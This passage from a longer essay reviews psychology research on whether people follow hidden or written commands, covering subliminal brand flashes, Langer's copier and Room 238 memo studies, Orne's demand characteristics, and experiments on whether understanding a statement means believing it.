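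The best evidence came ten years later, from the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues. They suspected that earlier researchers had chosen the wrong drink. People who always order Coke don't need to be reminded of it, so Karremans used Lipton Ice, an iced tea that most of his participants considered thirst-quenching but not their first choice. While participants worked on a computer task, the screen repeatedly flashed either "Lipton Ice" or nonsense syllables for 23 milliseconds at a time, about 70 times as long as Vicary's flashes. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water.

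In a second experiment the researchers also made some participants thirsty, by finding an excuse to give them salt. Scientific American, in an article by one of the researchers, gives the share in each group who chose the iced tea:

| | "Lipton Ice" flashed | No subliminal message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirsty | More than 80 percent | 30 percent |
| Not thirsty | About half | 20 percent |

This is a very large effect for a word that people didn't notice. The article says repeatedly that only thirsty people respond to such messages, but in its figures the flashes also seem to have influenced people who weren't thirsty, raising their figure from 20 percent to about half. Either the explanation is incomplete or some of the numbers are noise. After so many failures, this result needs support from other laboratories.

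Other experiments give some support to the iced tea result. In 2001 another Dutch team flashed "cola" and "drink" at students, who became more likely to ask for a drink afterwards, though not for a cola. In 2002 two researchers at Princeton put the word "thirsty" and pictures of cola cans into an episode of *The Simpsons*, and viewers felt thirstier than people who saw the normal episode. In 2009 Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues in Germany invented two brands of dextrose pill and flashed one of the logos during a computer game. The more tired the players said they were, the more they preferred the pills with the logo they had been shown. None repeats the iced tea experiment exactly, but Bermeitinger's comes closest because it also changed which brand people chose.

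Karremans's own group narrowed the claim in 2011. It found that the flashes worked only on thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but didn't drink it regularly, not on people whose favourite drink it already was. The flashes could also backfire. When the brand name appeared during a disturbing scene from *Trainspotting*, a film about heroin addicts, thirsty viewers chose the tea less often than people who had seen no flashes. The brand name may have picked up an unpleasant association from the scene, whereas a command to drink Lipton Ice should work the same way whatever film is showing.

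Most of these experiments didn't use commands. "Phone now" was a command, but nobody phoned. "Lipton Ice" is a name, "thirsty" is an adjective, and "drink" could be either an instruction or a noun. The researchers suggest that flashing a name makes it come to mind more easily when the person is about to choose. If so, the participants never had to recognise a command or decide who had sent it.

### The three of diamonds

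A magic trick gives better evidence for something like a covert command, because the magician disguises hints that the person can see and hear. Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn (2020) tested a trick in which a magician asks someone to think of a playing card while his words and gestures hint at the three of diamonds. He tells her to make the colours bright and vivid, which suggests a red card. He traces a diamond shape with his hands as he asks her to imagine a screen, then jabs the air three times where the symbols on the card would be.

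About 18 percent of the participants named the three of diamonds. Random choice would give about 2 percent, or 1 in 52. People tend to favour cards like the ace of spades and the queen of hearts, so the usual bias is unlikely to explain the result. Participants reported feeling free and in control of their choice, and those who chose the target card typically could not give the real reason.

This supports part of what Bandler and Grinder said about analogical marking, since the magician's hints influenced people without their realising it. But about four in five people thought of a different card, and those who chose the three of diamonds had no reason to prefer another. The magician also openly told people to think of a card, and presumably almost everyone did.

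Other psychologists have claimed that ordinary words can change how people behave even when nobody is offering them a choice. Carroll's *You are what you read* describes a well-known experiment in which John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked participants to make sentences from scrambled words and then find the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone else. More than 60 percent of those whose sentences contained words about rudeness interrupted within ten minutes, compared with about 40 percent of those given neutral words and fewer than 20 percent of those given polite ones. In another experiment by the same researchers, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

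These results, known as behavioural priming, have not held up well. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with more people and automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a follow-up, participants did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters had been led to expect it. The participants may have been responding to the experimenters rather than the words. Even if Bargh's original results were sound, they would not show obedience, because the scrambled sentences did not tell anyone to interrupt or slow down.

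The best-supported effects, on iced tea and playing cards, all involve a choice that someone else had already set up. Participants were going to take a drink or name a card anyway, and the options were about equally good. None of the experiments tried to get people to do something they objected to, so they can't show that this is impossible. But the technique doesn't seem to override people's wishes, since it fails to sell more Lipton Ice to people who already love it and has the opposite effect after an unpleasant film.

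The translator's choice between "burn" and "destroy" is of this kind. If both seem equally good, a word she has just glimpsed might influence which one she picks, but she would only type it, not carry it out.

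## The copying machine and the memo that asked only to be returned

Readers may also obey a visible command because they don't stop to think about it. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer argued that people often comply mindlessly, granting a request because it has a familiar form, without weighing what it says. If Langer was right, a stranger who wants something from a reader could often get it by copying the look of the requests the reader usually gets, with no need for odd capitals or a special projector.

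*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reported three experiments. The first, at a copying machine, became famous. The third, which used a written memo, is far less well known but more relevant to whether readers obey written commands.

### "Because I have to make copies"

An experimenter watched the copier in a library at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter said "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" (or 20) and asked to go first. Some of the 120 people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

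The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60 percent (9 of 15) | 93 percent (14 of 15) | 94 percent (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24 percent (6 of 25) | 24 percent (6 of 25) | 42 percent (10 of 24) |

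Langer and colleagues suspected that people follow a script, a stored routine for a familiar situation, in which they agree to a favour if given any reason. If so, an empty reason should work as well as a real one. If people instead weigh what they hear, an empty reason should work no better than none, because it tells them nothing new. For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as a real one. For large favours, it worked no better than giving no reason, and Langer and colleagues concluded that people start paying attention once saying yes takes some effort.

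The famous 93 percent is 14 out of 15 people agreeing after they heard the empty reason. Nine out of 15 agreed after hearing no reason, a difference of five people. If the empty reason had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time. Langer and colleagues got below the usual 5 percent cut-off by combining the people who heard the empty reason with those who heard the real one, and comparing them all with those who heard none. Half of the combined group had heard a real reason, so this comparison can't show by itself that an empty one works.

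Across small and large favours combined, 37.5 percent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 percent when given the empty reason and 62.5 percent when given the real one. The gain of 12.5 points from the empty reason has a standard error (roughly, how far chance typically shifts a result) of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The claim that an empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones depends on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of about 19, which is suggestive evidence at best.

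The design also has problems. The size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought, so any request to someone with a single page counted as large. People with short jobs may differ from people with long ones in other ways, such as how rushed they are. A man who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions, and he may have asked a little more nicely when he expected a yes.

None of this has hurt the experiment's reputation. In a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people rejected the plain request and accepted almost anything that had the form of an explanation. Language Log's *Generalization and truth* points out that both claims are false. People accepted the plain request nearly 40 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when the favour was small. They turned down the request with an empty reason half the time,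 and 76 percent of the time when the favour was large.

Language Log also points out that the plain request was shorter than the others, which may have mattered. It adds that "because I have to make copies" is such a silly thing to say that people may have given way out of pity, bemusement or "reluctance to argue with an idiot". Someone who gives way for one of those reasons has listened to the excuse and judged it, so she isn't complying mindlessly.

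### When other researchers tried it

Valerie Folkes ran four studies, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), to test whether people at a copier listen to the reason given for a request. In the first, with 82 people, the experimenter gave either a reason that was under her control, "because I don't want to wait", or one that wasn't, "because I feel really sick". Both reasons have the same familiar form, but people gave way less often when she just didn't want to wait. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, included the original requests and did not reproduce Langer's result. In the fourth, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and again concluded that people pay attention to what they hear.

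Langer and her co-authors replied that these results did not change their position, because people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is surely true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. It is also hard to test without predicting beforehand when people will be mindless. The 1978 paper predicted mindlessness when a request has a familiar form and involves little effort. A request to go first "because I don't want to wait" has about as familiar a form as any, so on that account Folkes's participants shouldn't have cared which reason they heard, unless she was asking for large favours.

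Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, did reproduce Langer's pattern of compliance, but they still rejected the theory because they found that people were mindful in situations that should have made them mindless. They argue that compliance is the wrong thing to measure. This seems right, because a person can agree to a silly request after thinking about it, or refuse a sensible one without thinking.

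*Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) describes a later experiment on who gives way. Scott Key and colleagues tested 129 students and measured how much each of them enjoys thinking hard. People who score highly on this measure tend to be harder to persuade, so they should have given way less often if giving way were a failure to think, but they gave way just as often as everyone else. Students who keep a close watch on their own social behaviour gave way less often than others, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to avoid a scene. The researchers suggest that these students cared more about getting the copies they had been told to make. If so, they put an instruction from someone in charge ahead of a request from a stranger.

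The article calls the experiment a replication, but it gives no compliance rates, so it doesn't show whether the empty reason worked again. A large, exact repeat of the original is hard to find. *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, covers 64 studies and the known attempts to repeat them. It includes another of Langer's experiments but not this one.

The behavioural science consultancy Irrational Labs describes two looser tests of the theory. In 2018 Heino and colleagues sent text messages to teenagers who had agreed to wear a motion tracker for a week. Some messages began "Because your participation is precious" and others gave no reason. The reason made no reliable difference to how long the teenagers wore the tracker, which was about 75 hours on average. But wearing a tracker every day for a week is quite a large favour, so Langer's theory doesn't predict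 much of an effect.

The other test is more of a problem for the theory. In 2019 Farley and colleagues had people ask strangers either to fill in a questionnaire or to lend their phone. About 45 percent agreed to each request when it was plain. When the person asking added "Feel free to say no", 76 percent agreed to the questionnaire and 95 percent lent their phone. If people grant favours because they aren't thinking, a reminder that they can refuse ought to make them refuse more often. A defender of Langer could answer that people respond to "feel free to say no" as a polite formula, without taking in what it means, but then almost any result would fit the theory.

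### A questionnaire from George L. Lewis

Langer and colleagues thought people deal with their mail in the same automatic way. For their second experiment, they picked 40 names from the Manhattan telephone directory and 40 doctors from the Yellow Pages, and mailed each a pointless questionnaire. Its five questions included whether forests or playgrounds are more enjoyable places to spend time. The covering letter had no letterhead. It either requested or demanded a reply, and either ended with thanks from "George L. Lewis" or had no signature.

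The researchers assumed that people are used to signed requests and unsigned demands, so they called these forms congruent. They called unsigned requests and signed demands incongruent. They expected the congruent letters to work better on the doctors, who presumably got a lot of formal mail, and the form to make no difference to the others.

Among the doctors, 11 of 20 answered a congruent letter and 6 of 19 an incongruent one. If the form of the letter didn't matter, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The people from the telephone directory answered congruent letters less often than incongruent ones, 4 of 20 compared with 7 of 19. Langer and colleagues found a significant difference by comparing the doctors who got congruent letters with everybody else in the experiment.

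They then suggested, "on second thought", that the people from the directory were mostly office workers, whose bosses write to them in the other two forms. That may be so, but the researchers didn't check what sort of mail either group received. If they decide which forms were familiar only after seeing the results, they can make a theory about familiar forms fit any result.

Altogether, 28 of the 78 people whose letters arrived sent the questionnaire back. So nearly two-thirds did not obey a stranger's letter, although it came with a stamped envelope and the questionnaire would have taken a minute or two.

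### Room 238

For the third experiment, Langer and colleagues fixed this problem by finding out beforehand which form was familiar. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center. Unsigned requests, such as "Please make 20 copies of this", made up 68 percent of the memos, so this time they counted the unsigned request as congruent and the other three forms as incongruent.

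They then sent each of 40 secretaries a sheet of paper through the interoffice mail. Half of the sheets carried the request "I would appreciate it if you would return this paper immediately to Room 238", and the other half carried the demand "This paper is to be returned immediately to Room 238". Some ended with "Sincerely, John Lewis", and the others had only the code R374-021-A at the bottom. The sheets had nothing else on them, and the building had no Room 238. The mailroom staff put aside the sheets that came back.

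The sheet's only purpose was to give the command, so the command wasn't strictly embedded. But the study has two advantages as a test of obedience to written commands. Each secretary got a short, plain instruction that was clearly meant for her, which takes care of the early steps between reading a command and acting on it. The study also doesn't need a comparison group, because nobody sends a sheet of paper to a nonexistent room without being told to, so when a secretary returned the sheet, the command was the cause.

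Ten secretaries received each version:

| Share who returned the memo | Unsigned | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | 90 percent | 70 percent |
| Demand | 50 percent | 60 percent |

In total, 27 of the 40 secretaries did what the memo said. Because the sample is so small, the true rate among secretaries like these could be from about half to four-fifths. Even half would be a high rate of obedience to a pointless command, and higher than the rate for the most effective label in the warning-label thesis.

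Langer and colleagues cared more about the difference between the forms. Nine of the ten secretaries who got the familiar kind of memo returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another kind. They reported this difference as significant (*p* < .05), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5 percent of the time.

A more suitable calculation for such small groups is Fisher's exact test. Suppose that the form made no difference, so that the same 27 secretaries would have returned whatever version they got. The test works out how often at least nine of those 27 would land in the familiar-memo group if somebody dealt the 40 secretaries into groups at random. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*, the probability is

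[C(27, 9) × C(13, 1) + C(27, 10)] ÷ C(40, 10) = 69,365,010 ÷ 847,660,528 ≈ 0.08

So a result favouring the familiar memo this strongly would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. That figure is one-sided, and counting equally unlikely results in either direction raises it to about 12 percent. The paper's own test also gets below 5 percent only if it is one-sided, and a two-sided version would give about 8 percent.

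A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction and had searched the rubbish for evidence to support that prediction. But the result is fragile. If one more of the ten secretaries had thrown the familiar memo away, the one-sided figure would have been about 23 percent.

The table can also be read more simply, as showing that people respond better when asked nicely. Sixteen of the 20 secretaries who got a request returned the memo, compared with 11 of the 20 who got a demand. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 9 percent of the time, nearly the same as for the familiar form. So the data support this reading about as well as they support mindlessness. Langer and colleagues speculate that compliance might have reached 100 percent if they had matched each memo to the individual secretary's habits, but the table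 gives little reason to expect that.

That leaves the 27 out of 40, which doesn't depend on comparing the forms. This figure comes from one building in the 1970s, and repeats of the memo experiment are even harder to find than repeats of the copier experiment.

### Thirty-two pieces

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes other people who obeyed written commands that were just as pointless and took much more work. For his research on hypnotists' control over people, Orne needed a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse to do.

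His team first tried a boring task. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked them to add every pair of neighbouring numbers, which took 224 additions per sheet. At one addition a second, the task would have taken more than five days without sleep. The experimenter took the participant's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually", and left. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did.

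The team then made the task obviously useless. After finishing each sheet, the participant had to pick up a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces, go on to the next sheet and then pick up another card. Orne expected people to quit once they realised that all the cards were the same. Instead they went on for several hours, with little sign of hostility.

Orne calls this work highly informal, and each group had only three or four people. Still, he never found a task that participants would refuse, though he didn't try any that involved severe pain or exhaustion.

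These results don't fit well with Langer's theory that people stop being mindless when a request takes effort, since Orne's participants did several hours of arithmetic. Langer and colleagues also suggest that being in a laboratory makes people self-conscious, which encourages thought and disrupts habits. By their account, the participants should have been thinking, and they had plenty of time to do so, but they still tore up their work.

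Orne asked the participants why, and nearly all of them had found a purpose in the task, typically thinking it was some kind of endurance test. They were wrong about the details, but they had good reason to assume that a researcher who had invited them to an experiment wanted something from it. The experimenter had also told them to do what the cards said. A card found in the corridor would presumably have had less effect.

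Orne (1966), in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, gives more evidence that participants judge what they put up with. A person who does a monotonous task for hours without complaint will resent waiting 15 minutes for the experiment to start. Someone who doesn't mind giving several blood samples gets annoyed if the experimenter misses the vein and has to try again. Orne's explanation is that people accept discomfort the experiment needs but not discomfort caused by incompetence. To make that distinction, they have to think about what the discomfort is for.

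Orne also claimed that participants try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and then help to produce it. He called the cues they use demand characteristics. In one of his experiments, two groups each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, food and water. One group had signed a release form and had a red button to press if they couldn't stand it any longer. Although the room didn't deprive them of sensory stimulation, that group showed some of the changes on psychological tests that other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation.

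Later research suggests that this eagerness to help is usually weak. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants such cues. On average, the cues had a small effect, moving responses about a fifth of a standard deviation in the expected direction, though in some studies they probably moved them the other way. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, found no change in behaviour. Participants in these studies weren't told to do anything as useless as tearing up their own work, but the results make it less likely that Orne's participants were just desperate to please. People seem to respond far more to an instruction they have agreed to follow than to a hint about what somebody would like.

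### Why send it back?

The secretaries may have returned the memo without thinking, or they may have trusted the interoffice mail and seen no harm in returning it. Langer and colleagues prefer the first explanation because they believe a secretary who thought about the memo would not have returned it.

That belief is questionable. Returning the memo meant putting it in an envelope and dropping it in a tray, whereas ignoring it could have caused trouble if Room 238 belonged to somebody important. The code at the bottom looked like part of a filing system, and "immediately" suggested that someone was waiting. A secretary could have thought about this for ten seconds and decided that somebody had sent out the wrong sheet and wanted it back, and finding out more would hardly have been worth the effort.

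The responses to the unfamiliar memos are also hard to explain by autopilot. Sixty percent of the secretaries who got an unfamiliar version returned it, although in Langer's theory an unfamiliar form makes people think, and thinking should have stopped them. Either the form didn't make them think, or they thought and returned the memo anyway.

Trust could also explain why about two-thirds of the secretaries obeyed a memo that came through their employer's own mail, while just over a third of the people in the second experiment obeyed a letter from a stranger. But the people and tasks were different, and the questionnaire took longer than the memo, so this is only weak evidence that the source mattered.

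The autopilot explanation has some merit. *Matters of mind* (1992) describes mindlessness as relying too much on distinctions drawn in the past and so missing what is new in a situation. Here the room number was new, and 27 people who worked in the building apparently didn't notice that it was wrong, or didn't care. Few people know every room number where they work, but a secretary who wanted to know what the memo was for could have gone to look for Room 238. Orne's participants may also have come up with the endurance-test explanation only when he asked them. Similarly, the people who thought of the three of diamonds couldn't say what had really influenced them.

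Both explanations may be partly right. Langer and colleagues write that people ignore some information because they already know it from seeing the same thing many times. A secretary who has handled thousands of genuine memos has learned that the interoffice mail is reliable, and has probably stopped asking whether it is. That is a habit, but also a sensible policy, because a secretary who investigated every memo would get very little done. The policy fails when someone misuses the mail, as the researchers did harmlessly here and as scammers do when they imitate a trusted sender to get money.

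Nobody asked the secretaries what they thought the memo was for, though that was the obvious first step. Another useful test would be to send half of them the same memo by ordinary post, from an address outside the building. If the memo's form is what matters, both groups should return it at about the same rate. If the secretaries were trusting the interoffice mail, they should throw away most of the copies from outside.

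## Does understanding a sentence mean believing it at first?

The memo about Room 238 implied that the room existed, and most of the secretaries acted as if it did. Perhaps they believed the room existed as soon as they understood the sentence, and doubting it would have required an extra step they had no particular reason to take.

Some psychologists and philosophers think that people at first believe every statement they understand. Their theory doesn't cover commands, but a text can contain both statements and commands, and a false statement may persuade a reader to obey the command next to it.

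### Two libraries

The dispute goes back to the seventeenth century. René Descartes thought that a person can understand an idea before deciding whether it is true. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, so a person who then finds it false has to undo the acceptance. Psychologists call these the Cartesian and Spinozan views. The acceptance Spinoza described is also called provisional acceptance, because it may last only until the reader has checked the idea.

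Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain the difference by imagining a library of a few million books, only a small number of them fiction. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag hasn't been read yet. A Spinozan librarian saves a lot of work by tagging only the novels, but a novel that has just arrived looks exactly like nonfiction.

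Once both librarians have caught up with their work, a visitor can't tell from their answers which system they use. But suppose somebody slips *The War of the Worlds* onto the shelves and keeps the librarian from reading it. If a visitor asks what kind of book it is, the Cartesian librarian will say he doesn't know yet, but the Spinozan librarian will say it is nonfiction.

Researchers can test the theory by interrupting people just as they learn whether a statement is true. On the Cartesian view, the interruption should harm their memory of true and false statements equally. On the Spinozan view, it should not harm their memory of true statements, which need no tag, but should leave them thinking some false statements are true.

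### A twyrin is a doctor

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students they would learn Hopi words the way travellers pick up a language, but the words were invented. A computer showed each student 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end, the computer asked questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" She could answer "true" or "false", or say that she had received no information or had never seen the statement.

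| | Remembered as true | Remembered as false | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True statement, no tone | 55 percent | 22 percent | 23 percent |
| True statement, tone | 58 percent | 17 percent | 25 percent |
| False statement, no tone | 21 percent | 55 percent | 24 percent |
| False statement, tone | 33 percent | 35 percent | 32 percent |

The tone hardly affected memory for true statements, but it cut correct answers about false ones from 55 to 35 percent. The Spinozan view predicts this asymmetry. The students don't seem to have guessed "true" whenever they were unsure, because when asked about statements they had never seen, they called 8 percent false and 3 percent true.

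The results are less dramatic than the theory, though. Correct answers about false statements fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12. The other 8 points went to the last column, which is closer to what the Cartesian librarian would say. After an interruption, students were about equally likely to call a false statement true, call it false, or do neither. The rise in false statements called true, from 21 to 33 percent, matters most for the theory, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 33 percent comes from at most 70 answers.

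The experiment could also have tested the theory more directly. Some statements came with no verdict, and on the Spinozan view people should keep treating those as true, but the final test didn't include them.

A second experiment tested whether people can avoid believing something false if they know in advance that it is false. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men, and the word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face to indicate whether the man was really happy. When a tone interrupted the women, their correct answers about false smiles fell from 65 to 35 percent, and knowing beforehand that a smile was false didn't prevent the drop. Their answers about genuine smiles barely changed.

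Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people can't easily choose to start from disbelief. But each woman saw only one interrupted false smile with the warning first and one with the warning afterwards. After dropping two participants, the researchers had just 18 answers of each kind to compare. With so few answers, a warning could help quite a lot and still make no visible difference.

The third experiment used speed-reading instead of interruptions. Students learned about an imaginary animal called a glark, which has white fur, then judged some statements about it and only speed-read others. If they had speed-read a false statement, such as "Glarks have brown fur", they were more likely to call it true when they judged it about ten seconds later. They judged false statements correctly 83 percent of the time without speed-reading them first and 76 percent of the time after speed-reading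 them. If they had judged the statement the first time, they did better the second time.

This is closer to everyday reading, since people skim a lot of what they see. Another possible explanation is that the statement felt familiar and the students took familiarity as a sign of truth. The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, cite research in which repetition made people rate even "The Earth is a perfect square" as somewhat truer. They think the simplest explanation is that exposure causes belief. But if people use familiarity as a clue when answering a question, the students may have remembered the sentence without believing it until they were asked about it.

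### False statements in red

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether people also base decisions on such beliefs. Participants read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. The researchers told them that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The false statements made the crime look worse in one report and less serious in the other. Half of the participants also had to press a button whenever they saw a 5 in a row of moving digits. Afterwards everyone recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years, according to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's account in *Thinking is Believing* (2013).

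The table combines Mandelbaum's rounded figure of 11 years with more exact ones from the online essay collection Read the Sequences.

| Average sentence | Distracted | Not distracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statements made the crime look worse | About 11 years | 7.03 years |
| False statements excused the crime | 5.83 years | 6.03 years |

Distracted readers gave the criminal a prison sentence nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse. The false statements also affected how dangerous and how likeable they found him. For readers who could concentrate, the false statements did not significantly change the sentence. In another experiment in the same paper, people read under time pressure instead of distraction and gave opinions of a college student instead of a criminal. They again believed the false information.

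Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the participants must have believed the red statements, because they used them as premises. This is a good point, and it makes the experiment more relevant to obedience than the one about Hopi words, where misremembering what a twyrin is was a harmless mistake. These readers recommended extra years in prison because of claims that the researchers had told them were false.

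In the table, however, distraction added about four years to the prison sentence when the false statements made the crime look worse, but took off only about two and a half months when they excused it. If distracted readers believed whatever was in red, the false excuses should also have had a large effect. Perhaps distraction also makes people harsher, which would hide the effect of the excuses. A distracted group that read the reports without any red statements would help settle this.

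Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the experiment with recordings. Their 74 French-speaking students heard a man and a woman take turns reading a crime report, and knew that one voice was reading false statements from unrelated cases. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false statements influenced both groups' judgements, by 0.48 standard deviations for those who were counting and 0.57 for those who weren't. An on-screen version very similar to the original experiment gave the same general result.

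Distraction made no difference here, so paying attention did not protect listeners from the false statements. This is also a problem for Gilbert's account, in which distraction matters because rejecting a claim takes effort. Following a story may take so much effort that even undistracted listeners have little to spare. In another of Pantazi's experiments, false statements had less influence when they came in a list. Listeners can reject a statement in a list by itself, but one in a story has already become part of their picture of what happened. False claims in emails and letters usually come in connected text, so these results are probably a better guide to their effects than the results with Hopi words.

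### Readers who know better

Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, argues that the distraction experiments may show only what people do when distracted, not whether they had provisionally accepted the sentence a moment earlier. A Cartesian librarian, for example, might normally leave new books untagged but put everything under nonfiction when rushed. He would make the same mistakes as the Spinozan librarian, even though he hadn't thought the books were nonfiction before the rush.

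Mandelbaum's best reply is a 1985 experiment by Wegner and colleagues. People sorted pairs of suicide notes into real and fake ones, and after each pair the experimenters told them whether they had been right. They knew from the start that this feedback was bogus. They still judged their own ability by it, even without a second task to distract them. But Mandelbaum also says the pace of the experiment left them without the mental energy to reject the feedback, which would have an effect similar to distraction. Peters adds that they may have forgotten the warning.

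Other critics have looked for statements that people can reject even when distracted. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) showed people faces with statements such as "This person owns a television". You learn something interesting about a person if that statement is false, but almost nothing if "This person walks barefoot to work" is false. According to Mandelbaum, distraction produced Gilbert's pattern for statements like the one about walking barefoot, but for statements like the one about the television, it affected true and false ones equally.

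Mandelbaum thinks this is an effect of memory. Someone without a television is unusual, so people think about him longer and remember him better. Mandelbaum also points out that readers can't know whether a statement would be interesting if false until they have understood it, so they can't use that to decide whether to believe it at first.

Both points are reasonable, but the one about memory also weakens the original experiments. "A twyrin is not a doctor" gives people nothing to remember except the word "false". Poor memory could therefore explain why the error appears for twyrins, if good memory explains why it disappears for televisions. In that case the experiments show that people lose track of corrections, but they don't show that people believed the statement when they first understood it.

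A second experiment by the same team tested people just after they read a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best". They had to decide quickly whether "optimist" was an English word. They were faster when the experimenters had said the statement was true than when the experimenters had said nothing about its truth. On the Spinozan view, people should have been equally fast in both cases, because they would treat an unlabelled statement as true.

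Peters also describes a memory experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), which comes close to testing directly how people tag statements as true or false. Participants read statements from Hans, who was always right, Paul, who was always wrong, and Fritz, who was right half the time. If people tag only what is false, participants who knew this in advance should have been especially good at remembering which statements were Paul's. Instead, they remembered which were Hans's and which were Paul's equally well, and were worse at remembering which were Fritz's. This suggests that people tag both true and false statements, and leave a statement untagged while they are unsure about it.

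Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, raised the simpler objection that people usually know something about what they read, but nobody knows anything about twyrins or glarks. They repeated the Hopi experiment with ordinary German sentences. Some were about things the 36 students were sure of, such as whether soft soap is edible, and others were about things they were unsure of, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur.

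| Correct answers about false statements | No tone | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students knew little about the subject | 55 percent | 45 percent |
| Students knew the subject well | 83 percent | 79 percent |

For unfamiliar subjects, the tone did the kind of damage that Gilbert found. For familiar ones, Richter and colleagues report no significant effect, but the drop from 83 to 79 percent only just missed significance. Chance alone would produce a drop like that about 6 percent of the time. I read the table as showing that knowledge protects readers well, though perhaps not completely.

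A defender of provisional acceptance could say that the students briefly believed soap is edible and only corrected themselves during the final test. Richter and colleagues tried to rule this out by limiting the time for each answer, in some cases to less than a second and a half. The tight limit did much less harm to answers about familiar statements the students had already seen than to answers about new ones. This suggests that the students had checked the familiar statements when they first read them.

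In another of Richter's experiments, people saw three-word sentences one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. They were slower and made more mistakes when the word was spelled correctly but the sentence was false. Nobody had asked them to judge whether the sentence was true, so they seem to have checked it automatically, and its falsehood made it harder to answer "correct".

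Gilbert and colleagues said in 1990 that if people could start out by treating a claim as false, interruptions should make them mistake true claims for false ones. Under the strong form of the Spinozan view, this can't happen. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that it does happen with implausible claims. This seems to me the most serious of the objections, because Gilbert's team had ruled out such a result in advance.

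### How the defenders reply

Mandelbaum's version of the theory predates that result but could still be consistent with it. He accepts that it sounds absurd to say that anyone who reads "dogs are made out of paper" believes it. In his view, readers do believe it, but they immediately form a much stronger belief that dogs are not made out of paper. He thinks they are aware only of the stronger belief because people can't observe their own beliefs directly. If he is right, any fast rejection could have followed an even faster acceptance.

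This makes the theory hard to refute but also less alarming, since a belief that lasts for a fraction of a second before a stronger one outweighs it will rarely make anyone act. Mandelbaum thinks such beliefs can affect behaviour, though. He suggests that someone who has just considered whether all dogs carry deadly viruses would probably sweat slightly on meeting a dog, but he doesn't report an experiment that tested this.

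Porot and Mandelbaum also respond to the objection that people in these experiments were just guessing. In a study described by Peters, Street and Kingstone showed people videos of speakers who were lying or telling the truth. People favoured "truth" only when they had to choose between "truth" and "lie", not when they could say they were unsure. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that such critics usually rely on studies without any distraction. But Peters reports that Street and Kingstone interrupted some viewers with a tone. A better reply is that Gilbert's students could also avoid choosing, since one of their buttons meant "no information". That reply works for the experiment with Hopi words but not for the one with smiling men, where the only answers were "true" and "false".

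Porot and Mandelbaum think that people have a separate ability to reject claims, that using it takes effort, and that people tend to use it when they feel that something they believe is being challenged. This is more plausible than the idea that people never check anything, and it fits the finding that sceptical people can reject information quickly. But Richter's spelling experiment suggests that some checking takes no effort.

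Critics can therefore offer other explanations for most of the evidence that people always believe, at least briefly, what they understand. Better evidence supports a weaker but still worrying claim, that people easily lose track of the fact that a statement is false. This happens most when the statement is plausible, the subject is unfamiliar, and the reader is busy or absorbed in a story.

### From believing to obeying

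None of this research shows that people provisionally obey commands. Mandelbaum limits his theory to thoughts that can be true or false. "Burn this after reading" is neither, so the translator has nothing to accept or reject. At most, she comes to believe that the writer wants the recipient to burn the letter, which is true but gives her no reason to burn it herself.

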